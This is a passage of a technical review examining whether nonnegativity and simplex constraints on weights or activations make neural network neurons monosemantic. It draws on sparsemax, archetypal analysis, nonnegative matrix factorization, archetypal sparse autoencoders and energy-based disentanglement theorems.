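The simplex contains dense weights as well as one-hot ones, so something other than the constraint has to favour the one-hot ones. The usual way to make weights sparse is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values, to the loss. On a simplex this sum is always one, so the penalty is constant and has no effect on training.

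*Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li and Rangapuram, 2016) shows that other convex penalties also fail to promote sparsity. The centre of the simplex, where all m weights equal 1/m, is the average of the m corners. A convex function's value at an average of points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. A convex penalty that treats all neurons alike has the same value at every corner, so it never penalises the densest weights more than the sparsest. The paper proposes non-convex penalties instead, such as the negative of the squared length, which is −1 at a corner and −1/m at the centre. The toy model without a gain has a similar pull towards sparse weights, because its signal is the squared length of the column.

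It also matters how the network produces its weights. A common method is softmax, which turns free numbers zᵢ, called scores, into exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Exponentials are always positive, so no weight is ever exactly zero. (Softmax linear units, a component of some language models, apply softmax to activations and do not constrain the weights.)

Martins and Astudillo proposed sparsemax as an alternative in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It returns the point of the simplex closest to the scores. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives the solution as max(0, zᵢ − τ), with the threshold τ set so that the results sum to one. Any score below τ becomes exactly zero. The first row below comes from *SSN* (2019), and the others multiply its scores by three and by five.

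| Scores | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.51, 0.28, 0.21 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 1, 0, 0 |

Sparsemax gives a one-hot result when the top score leads the next by at least 1. *SparseMAP* (2018) notes that sparsemax becomes more likely to produce zeros as the scores grow. But equal scores still give equal weights, so sparsemax can reach the corners without favouring them. *SSN* pushes the result towards a corner by requiring it to lie at least a distance r from the centre. For the scores in the first row, r = 0.6 gives (0.81, 0.19, 0), and r = 0.816, the distance from the centre to a corner, gives (1, 0, 0).

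A demanding task can also produce zero weights. Baig and Stepanyants (2024), in *Sparse learning enabled by constraints on connectivity and function*, analysed a single artificial neuron that stores as many input-output pairs as it can. Fixing only the sum of its absolute weights left the connections dense. Fixing the sign of each weight as well made some of them exactly zero and reduced the neuron's storage capacity. This result is about weight sparsity and doesn't show that the surviving weights belong to one feature.

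No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a network with simplex-constrained weights and then measures superposition or monosemanticity. One of the closest studies is *FSMLP* (2024), which constrains a forecasting network's weights to a simplex to reduce overfitting and improve prediction. It does not address whether neurons become easier to interpret.

### Archetypes and minimum volume

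Archetypal analysis, a factorization method introduced by Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman in 1994, describes each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, and each archetype as a weighted average of data points. In both averages, the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to handwritten nines. With three archetypes, it produces a narrow upright nine, a narrow sloping one and a wide upright one, and approximates every other nine as a mixture of these.

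In archetypal analysis, fitting the data is enough to push the archetypes outward, because archetypes that lie further apart can represent more of the data. With more than one archetype, there is a best fit that places them all on the boundary of the data's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the data. The data points are still represented as mixtures of these extreme archetypes.

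The mixtures can also be ambiguous. Alcacer and colleagues explain that the weights stop being unique once there are at least two more archetypes than dimensions. If four archetypes sit at the corners of a square, for example, the centre is the average of either diagonal pair, so nobody can tell from the point alone which pair produced it. The pair code confuses A and F with B and E in the same way, and making the weights sum to one does not resolve it.

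Simplex-structured matrix factorization constrains the mixing weights but not the factors. Vu Thanh and colleagues show that, without further requirements, its solution is never unique. For example, suppose the factors are u₁ and u₂, and a data point equals u₁, so its weights are (1, 0). Replacing the factors with 1.5u₁ − 0.5u₂ and 1.5u₂ − 0.5u₁ fits the data equally well, but the point's weights change from one-hot to a mixture, (0.75, 0.25), that also satisfies the constraint.

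One remedy is to choose the factors that enclose the smallest volume, which rules out such outward moves. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) states that the true factors are then the only solution, up to order, if the mixing weights are spread widely enough and the number of factors equals the rank of the data (its number of independent directions). The rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so the theorem does not cover superposition. Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, instead locate the flat faces of the region enclosed by the factors. This usually requires less spread in the weights, and their algorithms can also handle rank-deficient matrices.

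### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder twice can produce quite different dictionaries, meaning the sets of directions, or atoms, that it learns. To make them more consistent, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required each atom to be a weighted average of points in the data:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ, with aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

Using every data point would take too much computation, so the cⱼ are 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. A relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance from its weighted average of these centres. The simplex constraint applies only to the coefficients aᵢⱼ. The strengths with which atoms combine are nonnegative but need not sum to one. The network under study keeps its original weights, so its neurons cannot become more monosemantic.

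The method shares less with archetypal analysis than its name suggests. Alcacer and colleagues point out that the constraint does not push the atoms outward and that cluster centres are not extreme points.

Fel and colleagues compared the relaxed version with a standard TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest few atoms for each input. On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, reconstruction was almost the same, with an R² of 0.893 against 0.895. The relaxed version raised stability, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs, from 0.54 to 0.93. But the most similar pair of atoms within its dictionary was also more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 instead of 0.73.

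Fel and colleagues also tested the quality of the concepts by looking for the atom closest to each class direction in an image classifier. For the network ConvNeXt, the loosest relaxation they tried raised the average alignment from 0.17 to 0.56 with 32,000 atoms, but lowered it from 0.17 to 0.12 with 512 atoms.

The other test comes closest to measuring monosemanticity. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and measured how accurately the autoencoder's best single unit detected each object. Across four vision models, accuracy was 81 to 83 percent for TopK and about 95 to 96 percent for the archetypal versions. A unit that also responded strongly to other objects would produce false positives, so the higher accuracy suggests that the archetypal units are more selective. However, always answering "absent" would already be right 56 percent of the time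 with 9 objects and 80 percent with 20. The test also gave the dictionary exactly one atom per object, and DINOv2's activations have 768 dimensions, so the objects did not have to share atoms or dimensions.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute the stability result in *Ablating Archetypes*. In the original setup, every archetypal run starts with the same cluster centres as its atoms, so the dictionaries are identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same start and measured the distance between two runs' dictionaries, where a lower distance means greater stability.

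| Autoencoder | Distance, vision | R², vision | Distance, language | R², language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone gave more stable dictionaries and better reconstruction than the archetypal constraint did. In a separate language-model experiment, Brzozowski and Chung trained autoencoders with and without the constraint from random starting points. The constraint slowed the runs' convergence. After 50 million tokens (word fragments) of training, the distance between runs, by a slightly different measure, was about 0.35 with the constraint and 0.17 without it.

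These experiments are small, covering one class of images and one layer of the language model Pythia-160m, with no search over settings. But they are enough to show that the original comparison doesn't establish the constraint as the cause of the extra stability. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat the classifier and collage tests, so either the constraint or the k-means start could explain the gains there.

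## Evidence from nonnegative matrix factorization

Much of the hope for nonnegative weights comes from nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), although NMF constrains factors, not weights. The data might be a set of photographs, stored in a nonnegative table V in which each column lists one photograph's pixel values:

V ≈ WH

Each column of W is a factor that can be displayed as a picture, and each column of H lists how much of each factor goes into one photograph. W is not a network's weight matrix, but we can compare the factorization to a network by treating pixels as neurons and factors as feature directions. Two features then share a neuron if their factors are both nonzero at the same pixel.

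### The algorithm

The analyst chooses the number of factors, fills W and H with random positive numbers and then corrects the two tables in turn. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed rules that multiply every entry by a ratio. For squared error, the rules are

H ← H × (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The products inside the brackets are matrix products, while the outer multiplication and the division work entry by entry. Each numerator measures how well a factor matches the data, and each denominator measures how well it matches the current approximation WH. If the approximation is too small where the factor is large, the ratio is above 1 and the entry grows.

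For a single picture with two pixels, at 2 and 0, one factor (1, 1) with a coefficient of 1 gives the approximation (1, 1). The ratio for the coefficient is (2 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 1, so the coefficient stays the same. The ratios for the factor are 2/1 and 0/1, so the factor becomes (2, 0) and the fit is exact.

These ratios are never negative, so no entry changes sign, and an entry that reaches zero stays there. Lee and Seung proved that the error never increases between steps. The algorithm can still settle on a suboptimal solution, and different random starts can lead to different factors.

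### Faces and encyclopedia articles

In 1999, Lee and Seung applied NMF and two older methods to 2,429 photographs of faces, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 by 19 pixels. They used 49 factors for each method.

| Method | Constraint | What the factors looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization | Each photograph uses exactly one factor | Typical whole faces |
| Principal components analysis | Factors are orthogonal, with entries of either sign | Whole faces, some distorted |
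| NMF | No negative entries in W or H | Mouths, noses and other local parts |

Principal components rebuild a face through additions and subtractions that partly cancel, so a single component often has no obvious meaning. NMF only adds factors, so if one factor puts a moustache on a clean-shaven face, no other factor can remove it. Many entries of both W and H were zero.

The algorithm also rescaled each factor so that its pixel values summed to one. This simplex constraint did not affect which parts emerged, because rescaling the coefficients can offset any change in the factors' scale.

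The pixels did not become monosemantic. The factors included several versions of the mouth and nose in different positions or shapes, so a pixel near the mouth could belong to more than one factor. The same was true of words in Lee and Seung's other experiment, where they extracted 200 factors from counts of 15,276 words in 30,991 encyclopedia articles. The factors grouped related words into topics, and "lead" was prominent in two of them, once with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and once with "person", "rules" and "law". NMF separated the two meanings of "lead" using the words that appeared with it, but both topics still used the same coordinate for the word.

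Neither experiment created pressure towards superposition, because both used far fewer factors than input dimensions (49 factors for 361 pixels, and 200 factors for 15,276 words).

Lee and Seung also described NMF as a neural network in which hidden units generate the pixels through excitatory connections only. They noted that a network working in the other direction, from pixels to parts, would also need inhibitory connections. For example, suppose the factors are (1, 1) and (0, 1) and the picture is (3, 5). The first coefficient is 3, which accounts for 3 of the 5 units in the second pixel, so the second coefficient is 5 − 3 = 2. Computing the second coefficient takes a weight of −1 on the first pixel, even though neither factor has a negative entry.

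### When the factors are the true parts

A good fit does not show that NMF has found the real parts. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W and H with WQ and Q⁻¹H leaves their product unchanged. This is harmless if Q only reorders or rescales the factors, but if Q mixes them, the new factors are different. Nonnegativity rules out all such mixtures only if each one would create a negative entry.

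Nonnegativity alone often does not determine whether the factors are parts or whole pictures. Suppose the data consist of two pictures with two pixels each, (3, 1) and (1, 3). The factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have one pixel each, fit the data exactly. So do the factors (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are the whole pictures, and many pairs in between. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden show that several different sets of factors fit exactly whenever every entry in the data is above zero. Adding the pictures (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the example would leave only the first pair of factors, because a nonnegative mixture can have a zero at a pixel only if every factor it uses has a zero there too.

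Donoho and Stodden then describe a type of image collection for which they expect NMF to find the true parts. Each image shows several parts, and each part can be in one of several positions. They require three things:

- Every image is a nonnegative sum of parts in particular positions.
- Every part in every position has a pixel that no other part or position uses. This is called separability.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

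In a network, separability would mean that every feature has a neuron to itself, though it may also use shared neurons. The condition therefore assumes much of what a nonnegativity constraint is supposed to achieve. It also rules out superposition, because it requires at least as many neurons as features.

Separability also determines whether a linear readout needs negative weights. A readout with only nonnegative weights cannot cancel another factor's contribution, so it can recover a factor exactly only from pixels that no other factor uses. Without separability, at least one factor has no such pixels, so its readout needs negative weights, as in the example with the picture (3, 5).

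To test their theory, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 pictures of a stick figure called Swimmer, which has a torso that never moves and four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's code returned factors that matched the 16 limb positions, but several of them also contained faint copies of the torso. The torso violates the theory's conditions because it is present in every image. Every image also shows each limb in one of its four positions, so attaching the torso to all four positions of any one limb fits the data perfectly.

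### A weaker condition than separability

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both factors a strong condition that most data sets do not meet. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits Huang and colleagues with a much weaker one, the sufficiently scattered condition.

The weaker condition is easy to picture with three factors. If each pixel's three weights are scaled to sum to one, the pixel becomes a point in a triangle. A pixel at a corner belongs to only one factor, and a pixel on a side belongs to two. Separability requires a pixel at every corner. The weaker condition requires the region spanned by the pixels to contain the circle that just touches all three sides, plus a technical requirement that usually holds. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) points out that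 each side must still have some pixels on it, so every factor must be absent from some pixels.

For example, suppose every pixel mixes two of the three factors in a ratio of 80 to 20, and all six such mixtures occur. The condition holds even though no pixel belongs to a single factor. With a ratio of 60 to 40, the condition fails because the pixels lie too close to the middles of the triangle's sides, and parts of the circle fall outside the hexagon they form.

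*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a theorem that if W and H are both sufficiently scattered and the number of factors equals the rank of V, the factorization is unique up to order and scale. An analyst could then recover every feature even if every neuron is polysemantic. Identifiability is therefore weaker than monosemanticity, and evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

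Like the minimum-volume theorem described earlier, this one does not cover superposition, because it requires the number of factors to equal the rank.

### Faces that did not split into parts

Even the success with faces depended on the photographs. Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, applied NMF to a different collection, the ORL database, and got factors that each covered the whole face. They attributed the difference mainly to the ORL faces being less carefully aligned. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated both experiments and got the same results.

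Hoyer's remedy was to fix how sparse the factors or their coefficients must be. For a list x of n numbers,

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

A factor's sparseness is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. For example, a factor that covers two of four pixels equally has a sparseness of 0.59. After each step, the algorithm replaces the factor with the nearest nonnegative one that has the chosen sparseness.

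On the ORL faces, raising the sparseness of the factors from 0.5 to 0.75 changed them from whole faces into local parts. On Lee and Seung's faces, Hoyer could produce either kind of result:

| Sparseness setting | Factors on Lee and Seung's faces |
|---|---|
| Factors at 0.8 | Local parts, as with plain NMF |
| Factors at 0.2 | Whole faces |
| Coefficients at 0.8 | Whole faces |

The result in the last row arises because each photograph may use only a few factors, so each factor has to account for more of the face. In network terms, the coefficients correspond to feature activity and the entries of W to the neurons that each feature uses. Here, making features rare conflicted with making each feature use few neurons.

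Sparse coefficients also helped with small patches of natural images, which Hoyer split into one channel for brighter contrast and one for darker. Plain NMF represented the patches with round blobs. With the sparseness of the coefficients set to 0.85, NMF produced edges and lines at various angles, which are widely considered better building blocks for images.

All of these runs used a nonnegativity constraint, so the constraint cannot by itself explain why only some produced parts. The evidence is also visual, since Hoyer judged whether the factors looked like parts, and there is no list of a face's true parts to check them against.

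### Too few factors

The uniqueness results assume the right number of factors, which in Donoho and Stodden's theorem is the number of parts multiplied by the number of positions. Swimmer has 17 components if the torso counts as one, but Donoho and Stodden's run returned 16 factors, so the torso had to merge with at least one other component.

A smaller example shows what determines which parts merge. Three parts, A, B and C, have one pixel each, and there are six pictures. Two show A, two show B and C together, one shows B alone and one shows C alone. Three factors fit perfectly. With two factors, the options are:

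| Factors | Squared error |
|---|---|
| A, and B merged with C | 1 |
| B and C, with A dropped | 2 |
| A and B, with C dropped | 3 |

Merging is best because B and C often appear together. The merged factor reproduces the pictures that show both, but it rebuilds B alone and C alone as the same picture, with both pixels at one half. No pair of factors does better, even with negative entries. If B and C never appeared together, merging them would be no better than dropping one, as with the linear networks described earlier.

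The merged factor is a feature direction that represents two parts. Someone who looked only at the factors would see one clean, local, nonnegative part and have no reason to suspect that it combined two.

Lee and Seung's encyclopedia topics may contain such mergers. The top words of one topic were "disease", "behaviour", "glands", "contact", "symptoms", "skin", "pain" and "infection", which could belong to one broad subject or several. To find out, one would have to rerun the factorization with more factors and see whether the topic splits.

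### How many more factors nonnegativity needs

The nonnegative rank of a table is the smallest number of nonnegative factors that reproduces it exactly. It can be larger than the ordinary rank, which counts the factors needed when entries may have either sign. The standard small example is

1 1 0 0

1 0 1 0

0 1 0 1

0 0 1 1

The sum of the first and last rows equals the sum of the middle two, so any row can be computed from the other three, and the rank is 3. But three nonnegative factors are not enough. A nonnegative factor adds a positive amount to every entry where its rows and columns cross, and no other factor can cancel it, so none of those entries can be 0. No single factor can contribute to two of the 1s at (row, column) positions (1,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,4), because it would also contribute to a 0. Each of these four 1s therefore needs its own factor, so the nonnegative rank is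 4.

Three factors are enough if only the coefficients have to be nonnegative. With the factors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 2, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 2), the first row of the matrix is the first factor, and the other three rows are the averages of the three possible pairs of factors. The subtraction has moved into the factors, which now have negative entries. Similarly, a network with nonnegative incoming weights can subtract through unconstrained outgoing weights.

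When both matrices in a factorization must be nonnegative, the number of factors needed can exceed the rank by any amount. Consider a table whose entry in row i and column j is (i − j)². Since this equals i² − 2ij + j², the rank is 3 however large the table is. Each row has a single zero, in a different column from every other row's. Rows built from the same set of factors have zeros in the same columns, so each row needs a different set. A table with 1,000 rows therefore needs at least ten factors, because nine form only 511 sets, and this minimum keeps growing with the table.

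The 4 × 4 table also shows that Donoho and Stodden's theorem, as stated, is false when parts have only two positions. The table is a miniature Swimmer without a torso. One limb occupies pixel 1 or 4, the other occupies pixel 2 or 3, and the rows show all four combinations. It meets the theorem's three conditions, which imply that the four single pixels are the only possible factors. But the four complete pictures are also nonnegative factors that fit the table exactly, with one picture per row. The sufficiently scattered theorem avoids this problem because it does not apply to a rank-3 table with four factors.

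### Factorizing a language model's neurons

Researchers have also applied factorization to the activations of trained networks. Plain NMF needs nonnegative data, but the neurons of many language models can have negative outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that most such work therefore uses semi-nonnegative factorization, in which the coefficients must be nonnegative but the factors may have either sign.

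This weaker constraint leaves the factors less certain because, as in simplex-structured factorization, they can move outward without worsening the fit. A unique factorization requires a further condition, such as sparsity or a penalty on activity. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for uniqueness in one such version of the problem.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, studied the MLP layers of three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP layer computes a large set of neuron activations and then combines them into an update to the model's running state. Shafran and colleagues recorded these activations for every token in 200 sentences about 20 concepts and factorized the resulting table:

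A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a feature, described by the neurons it uses, and Y gives the strength of each feature at each token. In the main experiments, the algorithm kept only the largest 1 percent of entries in each column of Z, or 5 percent for GPT-2, and set the rest to zero. Most comparisons used 100 features.

As with archetypal autoencoders, the model's neurons stay as polysemantic as before, because the constraint applies only to Y. The factorization can at best identify features that share neurons. The method also did not have to separate more features than dimensions, because 100 features is far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer.

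Shafran and colleagues first tested whether the features respond to recognisable concepts. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features matched the activations on the fitting sentences more closely than those on the other five. The features scored as well as or better than those of large public sparse autoencoders, and better than those of small autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of features.

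In the causal test, Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. For every feature, they tried seven strengths in both directions and kept the best result. The factorization beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for unrelated sentences from the average activations for sentences about the concept.

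This is good evidence that the features affect the model's output, although the effects were modest. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer. The comparison with autoencoders is less conclusive. Two hundred sentences are very little data for training an autoencoder, and Shafran and colleagues report that many of the small autoencoders had dense features or features that never fired. The public autoencoders had far more training data, but the test used 100 of their features chosen at random, while the factorization learned from sentences written to illustrate 20 clear concepts.

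### Neurons shared between weekdays

Shafran and colleagues also found that in GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day's feature also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays. Other features, chosen at random, shared few neurons with any of the day features.

To test whether these groups have different roles, they amplified each group in GPT-2 Large and measured how the model's scores for the names of the days changed. A higher score makes a word more likely to come next.

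| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | Not applicable |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |

The core neurons promote weekdays in general, and the others promote a particular day, with some spillover to its neighbours. This sharing need not be superposition, because the seven features are closely related and a neuron that responds to all of them may represent "day of the week", which would make it monosemantic. Superposition like that of the cat-and-car neuron would appear as overlap between unrelated features. The method is poorly suited to finding such overlap because it sets 99 percent of each feature's entries to zero, which removes any weak overlap from the description but not from the model.

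The same features also merge when the factorization allows fewer of them. Shafran and colleagues factorized the activations of GPT-2 Small into 400 features, then factorized the features themselves, reducing their number to 200, 100 and 50. On sentences about time, features for single days combined into broader ones, such as the weekend, and finally into one for days of the week. On more general text, some features with different meanings merged because they were grammatically similar. A feature's apparent breadth therefore depends partly on how many features the analyst chooses. More features are not always better, since the concept scores in one layer of Gemma fell as the number rose from 100 to 400.

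Shafran and colleagues checked whether the broader features reflect the model as well as the method by comparing the words each one promotes with the words its narrower components promote. In Llama, the broad features promoted 46 percent of their components' words, against 5 percent for randomly matched features. In Gemma, the figures were 37 percent and close to zero.

None of these factorizations had more than 500 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still scarce. Memory is one obstacle, because the standard algorithm stores the coefficients for every token at once. *DUNE* (2026) had to limit its semi-nonnegative factorization baseline to 400,000 tokens so that the coefficients would fit on a GPU.

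## Theorems on nonnegative activity with an energy cost

Three papers from an overlapping group of theoretical neuroscientists prove when each neuron in a network will respond to a single feature. They constrain the neurons themselves, whereas factorizing a network's activations leaves its neurons unchanged. Their proofs are the strongest theoretical argument that nonnegativity can produce monosemantic neurons. But only the activations must be nonnegative, and the weights can have either sign. The papers also penalize large activations and large weights, and the results depend on this energy penalty as much as on the sign constraint.

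The papers model biological neurons, which cannot fire at a negative rate and use energy when they fire. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof, which covers features that vary independently. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) found the exact condition for features that do not vary independently. *Convex Efficient Coding* then extended the condition to features whose directions in the input overlap.

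### Why a mixed neuron costs more

Let s be a list of feature values and z the activations of a layer. The 2024 version of the problem is

minimise ⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

subject to z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out and z ≥ 0

The angle brackets denote an average over the data, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity. The layer has no activation function, so the bias b_in has to be large enough to keep every neuron at or above zero on every input. The second equation requires a linear readout to recover every feature exactly. The weight penalty stops the network from shrinking its activations towards zero and compensating with very large readout weights.

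Suppose two independent features are each uniform between −1 and 1. The obvious code gives each its own neuron:

z₁ = s₁ + 1, z₂ = s₂ + 1

A neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus its squared mean. Here the variance is 1/3 and the mean is 1, so each neuron costs 4/3 and the pair costs 8/3. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + √2, z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + √2

The variance of each neuron is still 1/3, but (s₁ + s₂)/√2 can fall to −√2, so the bias has to rise from 1 to √2. Each neuron's activity energy is now 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and the pair's is 14/3. The weights contribute the same energy in both codes. Without the sign constraint, neither code would need a bias, both would have an activity energy of 2/3, and there would be no reason to prefer either.

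Whittington and colleagues prove the general case for independent features with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. If the variances of the neurons add up to a fixed total C, the lowest possible activity cost for a given set of incoming weights M is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code. The second term adds up the products of each neuron j's weights on every pair of different features. It is zero only if no neuron has weight on more than one feature. In the example above, the first term is 8/3, and the second is 0 for the separate code and 2 for the rotated one.

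A second theorem covers a network that receives only a mixture of the features, x = De, and has to reconstruct x. Here e lists the features, and the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long. In the lowest-energy linear code, each neuron still encodes at most one feature.

A separate proof covers the case where exactly one category is present at a time. With no bias, the activations can be nonnegative only if every category's weights into the layer are nonnegative, and the readout uses the least energy if the categories' directions are orthogonal. As shown earlier, orthogonal nonnegative directions cannot share a neuron, so each neuron responds to at most one category.

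### Range decides, not independence

The rotated code required a lot of energy because both features could reach −1 at once. That can't happen if the data fill the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1 evenly. Each feature still ranges from −1 to 1 and the two are still uncorrelated, but when one is at an extreme, the other is zero.

| Range of the two features | Separate neurons | Neurons rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
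| Square | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| Diamond | 7/3 | 4/3 |

In the diamond, the variance is 1/6 in every direction. Separate neurons still need a bias of 1 to keep their activity nonnegative, while the rotated ones need only 1/√2, so the mixed code uses less energy.

Dorrell and colleagues turn this into an exact condition, for layers with more neurons than features. Write s̄ for the features after subtracting their means, with signs chosen so that each feature's minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Separate neurons are optimal if and only if every set of weights w that mixes two or more features satisfies

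(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, and the second is the extra variance it has if the features are correlated. The right-hand side is the bias cost if the neuron were split into one neuron per feature. The weight-cost coefficient λ does not appear because, for a given size of code, separate neurons for each feature already minimize the weight cost. If even one w violates the inequality, the best code has some mixed neurons.

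An equivalent test is geometric. Let F be the matrix with (min s̄ⱼ)² on the diagonal and −⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ elsewhere. Features get separate neurons if and only if the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 lies inside the convex hull of the data. For both shapes in the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but extends outside the diamond. If the square's four corners are trimmed evenly, the features keep separate neurons until the shape is a regular octagon, with 17 percent of the square's area removed. With any further trimming, mixing takes less energy.

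Statistical independence guarantees a good range but isn't necessary. It is enough that each feature in every pair can reach its minimum when the other is at either extreme, however strongly the two are correlated in between. Whether the optimal neurons are mixed can depend on a single data point. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset for which the optimal neurons were all monosemantic, but when they deleted one point near a corner, they got mixed neurons.

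That sensitivity comes from requiring exact reconstruction. In another example, the data were the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 1 percent. With a strong penalty on reconstruction errors, each feature got its own neuron. With a weaker penalty, the network reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the features.

If sparse features are zero when absent, a neuron with positive weights on two of them reaches its minimum when both are absent, which is the most common input. Sparse features therefore tend to get separate neurons in a wide layer, even though their sparsity makes superposition attractive in a narrow one.

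### When feature directions overlap

In a real network, two features in a layer's input rarely have orthogonal directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* therefore lets the input be x = As, where the columns of A are the features' directions and may form acute or obtuse angles with each other. The network receives x, must reconstruct it exactly and is subject to the same penalties as before.

The result keeps the form of the earlier test. Features get separate neurons if and only if the data's range encloses an ellipse, but now the ellipse depends on the overlaps between directions as well as on the data. Let G = AᵀA be the matrix of overlaps and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. Then

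F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ

where D is a diagonal matrix with

Dⱼⱼ² = (⟨s̄ⱼ²⟩ + (min s̄ⱼ)² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (λGⱼⱼ)

The ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 must lie inside the convex hull of the data, and a technical condition allows the two to touch only along the feature axes. If the directions are orthonormal, G is the identity and F reduces to the 2024 matrix. The paper describes these requirements on the ellipse as the first necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in a form of semi-nonnegative factorization. Earlier uniqueness results, including those for NMF, gave conditions that were necessary or sufficient, but not both.

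Overlap matters because of the weight cost. If two features point in similar directions in the input, the weights are smaller when their hidden codes also point in similar directions, and with nonnegative activity the easiest way to do this is to share neurons. For the two independent uniform features above, with unit-length directions and small λ, the off-diagonal entry of F is about 4/3 times the cosine of the angle between the directions. Once that entry exceeds 1, the curve is no longer a closed ellipse and no data can enclose it. So if the directions are less than about 41 degrees apart, the features end up on mixed neurons even though they are independent.

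Overlap can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the features fill the square evenly, except that their sum stays between −1 and 1, which cuts off two opposite corners. With orthogonal directions, the best code mixes the features, because a neuron that computes their sum needs only a small bias. But if the directions are 120 to 153 degrees apart, the weight cost pushes the hidden codes apart about as strongly as the range pulls them together, and separate neurons become optimal. *Convex Efficient Coding* confirms both kinds of reversal in numerical examples.

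The test is hard to apply in practice because it requires the features' true ranges and directions. If researchers already knew these for a language model, they would have little need for the theorem.

The paper has a second theorem that does not need them. It is about rotations of the neurons' activity that keep all of it nonnegative. If the activity's range encloses one of a family of suitable ellipses, such a rotation can only reorder the neurons. The theorem therefore shows when the neuron axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that each neuron represents one feature, because neurons that mix features could also meet the condition.

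### Splitting one feature between two neurons

All these separation results assume that activity is a linear function of the features. The published version of the second theorem by Whittington and colleagues omitted this assumption. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and the corrected paper gives a counterexample showing why the assumption is necessary.

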